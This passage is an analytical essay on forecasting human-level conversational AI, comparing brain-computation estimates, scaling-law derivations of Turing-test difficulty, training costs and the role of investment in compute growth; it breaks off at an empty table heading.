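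A machine that only has to do what a brain does could need much less. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He relied mainly on three methods:

- Estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Kurzweil's count of cells and connections is a rough version of this.
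- Find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scale up, as Moravec did from the retina.
- Use the brain's energy supply to work out the most computing it could possibly do.

The energy method relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more than that many operations a second.

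Sandberg and Bostrom's two higher figures exceed this limit because they count the arithmetic needed to simulate the chemistry of nerve cells, which is far more than the cells themselves do. Similarly, simulating every atom in a pocket calculator would take far more arithmetic than the calculator does. The two figures are therefore poor estimates of what a talking machine needs, unless copying a brain in full detail is the only way anyone finds to build one.

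Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, based mostly on the first method. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and less than 10% likely that a machine needs more than 10²¹. He put less weight on estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also warned that it is easier to show that a given amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

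The next table shows how much each estimate would cost in AI chips at the end of 2025, when a dollar bought about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. The dates assume that price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | Cost of chips, end of 2025 | When $1 million buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted from MIPS by Grace | 3 × 10¹³ | $330 | already |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | $11,000 | already |
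| Kurzweil's 2005 book | 10¹⁶ | $110,000 | already |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, signals | 10¹⁸ | $11 million | about 2032 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $110 billion | about 2054 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10²⁵ | $110 trillion | about 2071 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures alone span seven orders of magnitude, or about 23 doublings. Covering that range would take 40 years at a doubling time of 1.7 years and 58 years at 2.5. Grace made a similar comparison in 2015, assuming that computing became ten times cheaper every four years. On that assumption, hardware for a simulated brain would cost the same as a person paid $100 an hour in 2027 using the lowest of the three figures, and in 2055 using the highest.

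Grace also pointed out that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would have cost only about $3 an hour to run in 2015. If his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, machines should have been replacing people by then. As with Blue Gene/L in 2005, this doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Because the estimates are so far apart, someone who thinks hardware matters most can always adopt a higher one.

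### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks none of these numbers is much use for forecasting. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation with Moravec and later forecasters, compares computation with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Brains and AI programs also use computation in different ways, and Yudkowsky argues that knowing less about these differences is no reason to expect the amounts to match.

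One difference Yudkowsky gives between brains and chips is how fast they can take steps in sequence. A typical nerve cell can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only a few steps one after another and has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip takes billions of sequential steps a second. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that a machine with good enough software could match a person with fewer operations than the brain uses.

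Yudkowsky also argues that the computing requirement falls as researchers learn more about building AI. A forecaster therefore has to know how fast that knowledge will grow and how much computing each advance will save, and nobody had a graph of either. In his view, Moravec and his successors had worked hard on the part of the problem that was easy to measure.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. He reasons that the moon travels through space and is very large, so he uses the trend toward longer ships to calculate when a ship will be as big as the moon. Ships really have been getting longer, but their size has nothing to do with whether they can reach space.

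In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued that more computing had improved AI both directly and by letting researchers run more experiments. Computing had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He wrote that forecasters should use computing, labour and time together, but that computing deserves "pride of place" because it has changed the most.

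Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, answered that methods can improve even when the number of researchers stays the same, because researchers keep adding to what is already known. She also asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, however much computing it had. It surely could not, which shows that the computing required always depends on the method, and that no amount would be enough for ELIZA's.

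Mark Xu, another commenter, tried to reconcile the two views. He proposed that more computing improves each method only within a certain range, beyond which the extra is mostly wasted, and that new methods mainly extend the range. If researchers find new methods soon after the hardware can support them, performance keeps rising with computing, even though no single method would have reached the same level. Kosoy thought this made innovation look surprisingly easy, and doubted that one smooth relation between computing and performance would hold across very different methods.

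Chess gives some support to both sides. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reported tests comparing Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computing by far more than a thousandfold. Hardware had therefore contributed more at the 1995 level of play. But the old software could not practically reach the 2015 standard on any hardware, so software looks decisive at that level.

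Kosoy also described how a brain estimate could still serve as an upper limit. Machines will match the brain once they have as much computing if its method is the best possible, and sooner if it is not. This argument holds only if engineers can find methods at least as good as the brain's. A count of nerve cells does not show that they can, though Yudkowsky's energy comparison does not rule it out.

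The commenters disagreed about Moravec's record too. Yudkowsky took Moravec's 1988 book as predicting human-level AI for about 2010. In it, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to match them by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast for some time between those dates. On that reading, Moravec did rather well for someone forecasting decades ahead.

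Yudkowsky also expected human-level AI to need a new kind of method. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 follow-up, finds that no such shift has happened so far and that more computing, together with gradual software improvements, has continued to produce better models. This supports Shulman's view that computing is worth tracking. It does not justify using the brain to estimate how much computing conversation requires, because a forecaster can accept that more computing makes better models and still not know how much is enough.

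### From prediction error to a Turing test

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed finding the threshold from how well language models imitate human text, without using the brain. They call this the direct approach. Developers train language models to imitate human text and can predict how good the imitation will be. As Sempere (2023) explains in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, one can then ask when a model's error will be so low that its text is practically as good as a person's.

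A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability q to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln q, which is near zero when q is close to 1 and grows as q falls. The model's prediction error, L, is the average of these errors over a large amount of human writing.

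No model can get this error down to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The lowest possible average, E, belongs to a model whose probabilities are exactly the true ones. If p is the true probability of the token that comes next, the excess error is:

**L − E = average of ln(p/q)**

Suppose an ideal judge reads a text and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge starts with even odds and knows how likely people and the model each are to write any given token next. If people would write "cat" at some point 3% of the time and the model would write it 1% of the time, seeing "cat" there triples the odds that the author is human. In general, each token multiplies those odds by p/q, where p is the probability that a person would write it and q is the probability that the model would.

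On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the odds means adding ln(p/q). When a person wrote the text, the judge's evidence therefore grows by L − E per token on average. The excess error that developers measure during training is the same quantity as the speed at which an ideal judge collects evidence. If the judge decides once the odds reach 10 to 1, then:

**tokens needed ≈ ln 10 ÷ (L − E)**

This rate is an average, because the judge's evidence fluctuates over the text. It strictly applies only to text written by a person, but Liu (2024) notes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that the rate is about the same for text written by the model if the model is close enough to human. Halving the model's excess error doubles the amount of text the judge needs to tell the model from a person.

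A scaling law supplies the remaining step, from computing to prediction error. The one that Barnett and Besiroglu use comes from a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann, who trained many models of different sizes in 2022 and fitted this formula:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The two fractions are the excess error due to the model's limited size and its limited training text, respectively. Both shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero, so a perfect imitation would take infinite computing. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's summary of the work, therefore puts human level slightly above E, and the judge's stopping rule determines how far above.

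Barnett and Besiroglu regard the result as an upper limit on the computing that a skill requires. In their example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, because most games are over by then. But a program doesn't have to pass for human to play well, since it can play Go superbly in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's.

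### Llama and the ideal judge

Llama-3.1-405B is a convenient test because it won 56% of its five-minute games with a persona prompt and because Meta has published its details, as OpenAI has not for GPT-4.5. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's team published the constants A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the excess error is:

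**406.4/(4.05 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.56 × 10¹³)^0.28 ≈ 0.046 + 0.083 = 0.129**

Dividing ln 10 (2.30) by 0.129 gives 18 tokens, or about 15 words, so an ideal judge would usually recognise this model's writing within a sentence.

Liu gives a shorter version of the law, which assumes that the developer divides computation between model size and training text in the best proportion. If C is the training computation in FLOP, the excess error is about 1070/C^0.154. For Llama's training computation this gives 0.123, almost the same as the longer formula. To sustain human-level conversation over twice as much text, a model needs about 90 times the training computation, and for ten times as much text it needs about three million times.

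These numbers are less precise than they look. The constants describe Hoffmann's models and training text, but Meta used different text and divided it into tokens differently. E is a bigger problem because nobody can measure it directly. Hoffmann's team estimated it at 1.69 per token by extending their curve to infinite size, and Liu converts this to 0.54 bits per character.

Other methods give different values for E. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The best compression of a large sample of Wikipedia gives only an upper limit for that text, about 0.86. These estimates come from different texts, so they need not agree exactly. But Llama's entire excess error is 0.04 bits per character, so an error of that size in E would either double the excess or eliminate it.

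### Why human judges need more text

No real judge knows how often people and machines would write each word. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human judges learn from the same evidence as the ideal judge, but more slowly by a constant factor, s:

**tokens needed by a human judge ≈ s × ln 10 ÷ (L − E)**

One can also think of 1/s as the share of the evidence that a person notices. For example, a judge may notice a strange joke but miss that a player uses a common word slightly too often.

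Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurement of s, so they asked their colleagues at Epoch AI to guess. The answers gave a range from about 10 to about 290, and Liu reports a middle value of 53. Liu then estimated s from Human or Not?, a web game with two-minute chats. Players judged correctly 60% to 70% of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens from the other side, which corresponds to evidence of 0.01 to 0.03 per token. For GPT-4, one of the models in the game, the scaling law gives 0.14 per token. Dividing this by the players' figures puts s between 5 and 14.

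This is a rough estimate, because the game used several models and Liu could estimate the training computation only for GPT-4. The exact value matters a great deal for a long test such as the one in Kurzweil's wager. If a player types 20 words a minute for two hours, the judge reads about 2,400 words, or 2,800 tokens. Liu's formula gives the training computation a model would need to last that long.

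| Slowdown factor | Text needed to expose Llama | Training computation to last two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 18 tokens | 5 × 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 10 | 180 tokens | 2 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 53 | 950 tokens | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 290 | 5,200 tokens | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |

Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama. If s is 290, Llama was already good enough for two hours of conversation, but if s is 10, a model needs about 40 million times as much computation as Llama. These guesses about how observant people are give a range of computing requirements almost as wide as the range of brain estimates.

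Unlike the brain estimates, this range could be narrowed by a simple experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for deciding quickly, and with about 90% accuracy, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The experimenters would then compare the volunteers with an ideal judge. Liu objects that a phrase that doesn't appear in the collected human text has no known probability. Liu suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities would be available.

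In Turing tests, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. No value of s can explain this result, because a judge who learns slowly from good evidence is still right more often than wrong. The judges were wrong so often because they had a mistaken idea of how machines write.

The prompt also complicates the estimate, because GPT-4.5 won twice as often with a persona as without one, even though it was the same trained model with the same prediction error on general text. A real judge can also ask questions, while the judge in the derivation only reads. A revealing question could let a person identify the machine much faster than any estimate based on small talk would suggest.

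The direct approach has so far overestimated the computing needed to fool ordinary judges. Llama passed even though an ideal judge would need only about 18 tokens to tell it from a human, fewer than a five-minute conversation usually contains. This fits Barnett and Besiroglu's description of the method as an upper limit. Liu's estimate calls for the same caution. Liu calculates that a model that writes scientific papers no reviewer can tell from human ones would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, and concludes that the first human-level AI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up language model of the present kind. But the cost of a near-perfect imitation does not support that conclusion if an imitation can be useful long before it is perfect.

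### The brain estimates compared with Llama

A finished language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so its running computation is easy to calculate. At ten tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone types, Llama needs:

**2 × 405 billion × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹² FLOP per second**

Llama's 8 × 10¹² FLOP per second is slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It is about a quarter of Moravec's figure as Grace converts it, or a twelfth if one instruction counts as one FLOP. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is more than a thousand times too high, and Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure is more than a hundred thousand times too high. At the speed of a human typist, about one token a second or less, Llama would need only about a tenth of its 8 × 10¹², or less than 10¹² FLOP per second.

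People who used estimates of the whole brain's computing as the requirement for typed conversation set it too high, most of them by a large factor. The estimates may still be right for the brain itself, since Llama does not see, walk or look after a body, and it has passed only fairly short tests. The computing Llama uses is an upper limit on what conversation requires, because a smaller model with better training might do as well.

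Yudkowsky expected that a machine could need fewer operations than a brain. For conversation, this looks right, though not necessarily for his reason. Llama needs fewer operations partly because it does only a small part of the brain's work.

However, Llama's parameters take up 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits at 16 bits each, about 6,500 times the 10⁹ Turing expected. Even at 4 bits each, they would take up 1,600 times his figure. By Moravec's estimate of one byte per connection, the brain has about 120 times as much memory as Llama uses at 16 bits per parameter.

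A machine that is fast enough may still have too little storage. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store the strengths of all the connections, which would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Carlsmith's FLOP estimates assume sufficient memory and communication, so using them to predict when a particular computer will match a brain requires accounting for those needs separately.

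### The missing cost of training

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running, because the program also has to work out how to change each parameter. For Llama this comes to:

**6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

A computer performing 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's estimate for the human brain, would need about 12,000 years to train the model. Once the model was trained, the same computer could run it twelve times between one user message and the next.

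Earlier forecasters had reasons to leave out the computing needed for training. For most of the history of AI, programmers wrote the software by hand, so forecasters measured the work of creating it in years of labour, as Turing did with his sixty workers. Kurzweil expected to get much of the software from brain scans. Even forecasters who believed in learning machines could compare them to a child, who learns to talk with the same brain it later uses for talking. On that view, a computer fast enough to run the machine is also fast enough to teach it in about twenty years.

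Moravec's computer would perform about 6 × 10²² operations in twenty years. Training Llama took 600 times as many, so if Moravec was right about the brain, the training was far less efficient than a child's upbringing. Moravec expected large computers to do the learning at the factory, but the date he forecast depends only on the price of the computer inside the finished robot.

Simpler systems already took far more computation to train than to run. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself during training. Carlsmith concludes that even if his estimates were right, hardware as powerful as a brain would not mean human-level AI was about to arrive.

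Including the computing needed for training also partly answers the old objection that hardware forecasts ignore software. Carlsmith points out that training turns computing and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so a forecaster can treat part of the software problem as a hardware problem and put it into the formula. Researchers still have to find a training method that works and collect enough text.

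Later forecasters focused mainly on the computation needed for training. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which drew on Carlsmith's work, used six estimates of the computation needed to train AI that would transform the economy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the lowest was 10²⁴ FLOP, for a machine that learns from as much experience as a person has in a lifetime, and the others ran from 10³⁰ to 10⁴¹. Training Llama took about 40 times the lowest estimate and less than a twenty-thousandth of the next. Cotra's higher estimates would have been bad guides to when machines would pass a Turing test, but this doesn't show that they were wrong, because conversation is a more modest goal than transforming the economy.

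Leaving out training changes the forecast date more than most of the disagreement about the brain's computing power does. Training Llama in a hundred days takes 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about half a million times the speed needed to run it. On the same budget, a developer could afford to train it 19 doublings after being able to afford to run it, or 38 years later at a two-year doubling time.

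At late-2025 prices, the arithmetic for one conversation with Llama requires about $90 worth of chips, although the memory to hold the model costs far more. Training the model in a hundred days requires at least $49 million worth of chips, and more in practice because chips rarely reach their peak speed. Developers can spend much more on training than on a single conversation because millions of users can share the cost of one training run.

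## The objection that commercial incentives drive progress

One objection to hardware forecasts is that commercial spending sets the pace of progress, rather than the improvement of computers. Training a model such as Llama takes tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and companies spend that much only if they expect the model to earn it back. People who raise this objection argue that investment produces the hardware trend, that better computers improve conversational AI only if someone pays to use them for it, and that companies build what sells, which may not be a machine that can pass for human.

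### Investment behind the hardware trend

Moravec wrote that doubling computer capacity every two years "became an industry given". Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat that pace, and those that fell behind lost business. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chips could not shrink much further. But research laboratories already had solutions to many of the problems, and chip companies paid to put them into production when the solutions were needed. Moravec concluded that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way".

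Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much effort this took. They treat growth as a product:

**growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity**

Keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reports an earlier version of the study, gives the decline in research productivity as 6.8% a year, which amounts to an 18-fold decline in a little over forty years.

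At a two-year doubling time, chip density doubles 21 times in 42 years. If each doubling was harder than the last by the same percentage, that percentage was about 15. By this rough calculation, a research staff that stayed at its early-1970s size would have managed about ten doublings, and chips would be less than a thousandth as dense. So anyone who projects Moore's law forward also assumes, usually without saying so, that the number of chip researchers will keep doubling about every ten years.

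Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that the result is unsurprising. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was at the start, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together. On this view, ideas have not necessarily become harder to find, and economists should not treat exponential growth as the normal case. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but a forecast that the doublings will continue still depends on someone paying for them.

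Money doesn't explain the whole trend. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold while chips became about two million times as dense, and few other industries could get that much improvement by hiring. Chipmakers could because silicon transistors happened to be a technology that engineers could keep shrinking for decades.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec blamed a shortage of money for the decades in which AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS. In the 1950s, AI researchers used the largest computers of the day, because the US government hoped for benefits such as automatic translation from Russian. The results disappointed, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik the government kept up moderate support in case AI suddenly succeeded. Military funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. It recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more research groups had to share it.

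| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

AI researchers used the entire gain in price-performance to buy cheaper computers for more people instead of faster ones. By 1990 the computers could hardly get any cheaper, and the power available to each program began to double every year. It reached 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998.

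Chess programs escaped the stagnation because they were good advertising. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored computer chess after 1960, and the publicity from winning was worth millions of dollars. Oil exploration and intelligence gathering also paid well enough to get time on the largest computers. The same industry supplied computers for chess and for conversation, but chess had sponsors and reached the human level almost thirty years earlier. This only partly supports the incentive objection, because chess is also a much easier problem for a machine that can search millions of moves.

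### The exchange between Hanson and Moravec

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer is supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it is the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it is the most powerful computer that any AI researcher can use, Moravec had to show that its speed also stayed near 1 MIPS. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990, and these contained thousands of small processors.

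Moravec replied that AI researchers could not have afforded a serious supercomputer even by pooling their budgets for decades. In 1992 he had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but communication between them was so slow that his robot-mapping program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He agreed that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would multiply each one's computing power by a hundred, which was worth about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, the remaining sites would still make faster progress.

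Moravec then made a simple model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, the hardware is ready in year 20. With ten researchers, each using a $10 million machine, it is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and a larger group gets more chances.

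Hanson answered that the model needed a formula for how quickly researchers succeed, given their number and the amount of computing they have. If adding people had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Almost nobody would accept that plan, because researchers learn things along the way that they could not learn all at once. Moravec conceded that a sudden large increase in computing power would expose other bottlenecks, but he still thought computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998.

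Hanson's other objection was that progress had followed computer speed only in fields such as chess and speech recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they saw them as limited by speed, and had worked on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec answered that human intelligence is mostly unconscious and needs both fast computation and an enormous store of knowledge. Language models have since made the distinction less important because they use a great deal of computing to acquire their knowledge from text.

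Another contributor to the commentary, Wlodzislaw Duch, recalled that a "5th generation" AI project advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and that not much came of it. The project had a goal and fast machines but did not solve the problem.

David Villa asked why nobody should spend $20 million just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec thought it would cost at least hundreds of millions and that nobody with that much money saw a need for it. He preferred to wait, because time increases computer power exponentially while money buys "merely linear increases". That is true of a budget raised once, but budgets can also grow exponentially, as they did after 2010. Moravec had expected market forces to bring in more money than any government programme, but he thought the product would be household robots.

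### What companies choose to build

Nvidia developed its early graphics chips for video games, which need the same simple calculation for every point of an image. Neural networks need similar arithmetic, so AI researchers could buy a cheap parallel computer whose development game players had paid for. Someone who projected AI budgets in 1998 would have missed this. In his replies to the commentators, Moravec mentioned graphics chips as useful specialised hardware, but suspected that such advantages might be fleeting.

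Companies also decide what to train a model for. A customer who wants a contract summarised has no use for an assistant that imitates a person by making typing mistakes and claiming to work in a café. GPT-4.5 won twice as many Turing test games in San Diego with a persona as without one, so a commercial assistant can seem much further from passing than its underlying model is. The financial reward for passing was also small. The Loebner Prize offered $25,000 for fooling half the judges, about a two-thousandth of the cost of the chips needed to train Llama in a hundred days.

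Human-level conversation has therefore been mostly a by-product of building useful assistants, which weakens the link between spending and the outcome of the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor. More investment will probably give models longer memories and fewer contradictions, which would help in a two-hour interview. But customers do not pay for a model's ability to invent a childhood and keep its story consistent under questioning, so a team that wants to win the wager may have to develop that ability itself.

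Most AI chips are still not used for the leading chatbots. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Moravec's distinction between the computers that exist and those AI researchers can use still applies, though the gap is far smaller than it was in 1990.

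### How much of the growth came from spending

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or about 1.6 billion-fold over fifteen years. In the same time, price-performance rises only 64-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years, and about 180-fold if it doubles every two years. Most of the remaining growth, a factor of roughly ten million or more, came from larger budgets.

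*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates the cost of each training run by adding up the staff, the energy and the part of the hardware's price that the run uses up. The cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 3.1. For models such as GPT-4, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up 2% to 6% of the total. If this trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

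If computation grows 4.2-fold a year and cost grows 2.4-fold, spending accounts for about 60% of the doublings:

**ln 2.4 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 0.61**

The result is similar for supercomputers. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. Cost therefore doubled nine times for every 13 doublings in performance, so about 70% of the growth came from buying bigger machines.

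A different breakdown, by Epoch AI, shows what the money bought. It fits trends to three quantities for 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training computation when it appeared.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | about a quarter |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | about two fifths |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | about a third |

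The three increases multiply to about 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. The two numbers differ because Epoch AI does not have all three figures for every model.

Faster chips also cost more. If their prices doubled every five years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, cheaper computing explains only about a sixth of the growth, compared with about two fifths under the cost estimates above.

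Developers cannot lengthen training runs indefinitely. Chips and methods improve during a run, so beyond a certain length it is better to start later with a shorter run. Epoch AI estimates that this limit is about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027. Without longer runs, the other two trends would increase training computation about 2.4-fold a year, doubling it every ten months instead of every six or seven. Developers could make up the difference only by buying chips faster than they do now.

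### Chip sales and spending in 2026

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are growing quickly. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The new chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled.

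OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, though part of that pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems.

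AI companies pay for much of this with money they have not yet earned. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to fund it. For one part of the programme, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of the chips are sold, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion but demanded 8.5% on the unprotected portion.

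Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of computing in the near future. The interest rates suggest that lenders see a risk further ahead, though the 8.5% rate may partly reflect that this debt is repaid last. If AI companies' revenue is lower than expected, lenders could quickly stop the growth they have financed.

### Two replies to the objection

Defenders of hardware forecasts can accept that money matters and argue that the profit motive is steady. If companies always want to make money, a forecaster can project their spending the same way as chip prices. As computing gets cheaper, people may also find more uses for it, and the sales fund the next generation of hardware. Axios calls this a "Classic Jevons Paradox", after the observation that people can end up using more of a resource in total when each use takes less of it.

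The decades before 1990 count against the first reply. Companies wanted profits then too, and they spent heavily on computers, but they spent hardly any of that money on conversation programs because nobody expected to earn much from them. A constant desire for profit does not produce steady spending on a particular product, because that spending depends on how much investors expect to earn from it, and a single success can quickly change their expectations.

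The second reply explains those decades better, but only for hardware. Cheaper computers created huge markets, and Moravec noted that computing and communications grew into the largest industry on earth. That growth paid for better chips, including the graphics chip, which eventually became useful for AI. Until then, conversation programs gained almost nothing from the growth. A forecaster could rely on the market to keep improving computers, but not to apply them to conversation by a particular date.

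After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, demand grew much faster than chips got cheaper. Epoch AI's sales estimates allow a comparison of Nvidia's main AI chips in the third quarters of 2022 and 2024:

- Buyers spent about $2.7 billion in the first of these quarters and $23 billion in the second, 8.4 times as much.
- The computing power they bought rose 11.3-fold.
- Computing power per dollar therefore rose only about 1.3-fold.

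A one-third increase in computing per dollar is unlikely to have caused an eightfold rise in spending by itself. Similarly, in 2026 developers kept buying more computing even though the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30%. The models had become useful enough for customers to pay more, whereas in the simplest version of the Jevons argument, people use more because the price falls. Cheap hardware still contributed, since developers needed it to build ChatGPT before ChatGPT had a market.

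The boom also gives the first reply some support. Training costs had already been rising 2.4-fold a year since 2016, when language models earned very little. Chip sales jumped during the boom, but the computation used in the largest training runs grew about four- to fivefold a year both before and after ChatGPT. Someone who projected that trend forward in 2020 would have predicted the size of later training runs well, even without knowing who would pay for them.

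AI capital spending cannot keep growing at its current rate for long, however. It is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, a rate that would multiply it tenfold in a little over four years. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if total spending more than doubled annually. It thinks this would require AI to start speeding up economic growth dramatically.

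The incentive objection also has a limit, because in some periods no amount of money could have bought enough computing power. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about 800,000 years to train Llama, and even a thousand of them would have needed 800. With price-performance doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, the chips for a hundred-day run in 2015 would have cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, assuming they ran at full speed. A few large companies could have afforded that if anyone had known how to train such a model. So a rich and determined sponsor might have obtained the hardware about ten years early, but not thirty.

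### What a fall in investment would do to the date

Suppose a machine needs 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training computation to keep up human-level conversation for two hours. Liu's formula gives this figure for the middle guess about how observant judges are. It could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but the example works the same way for any requirement. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement is 60 times as large, or 5.9 doublings away.

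| What happens from mid-2026 | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
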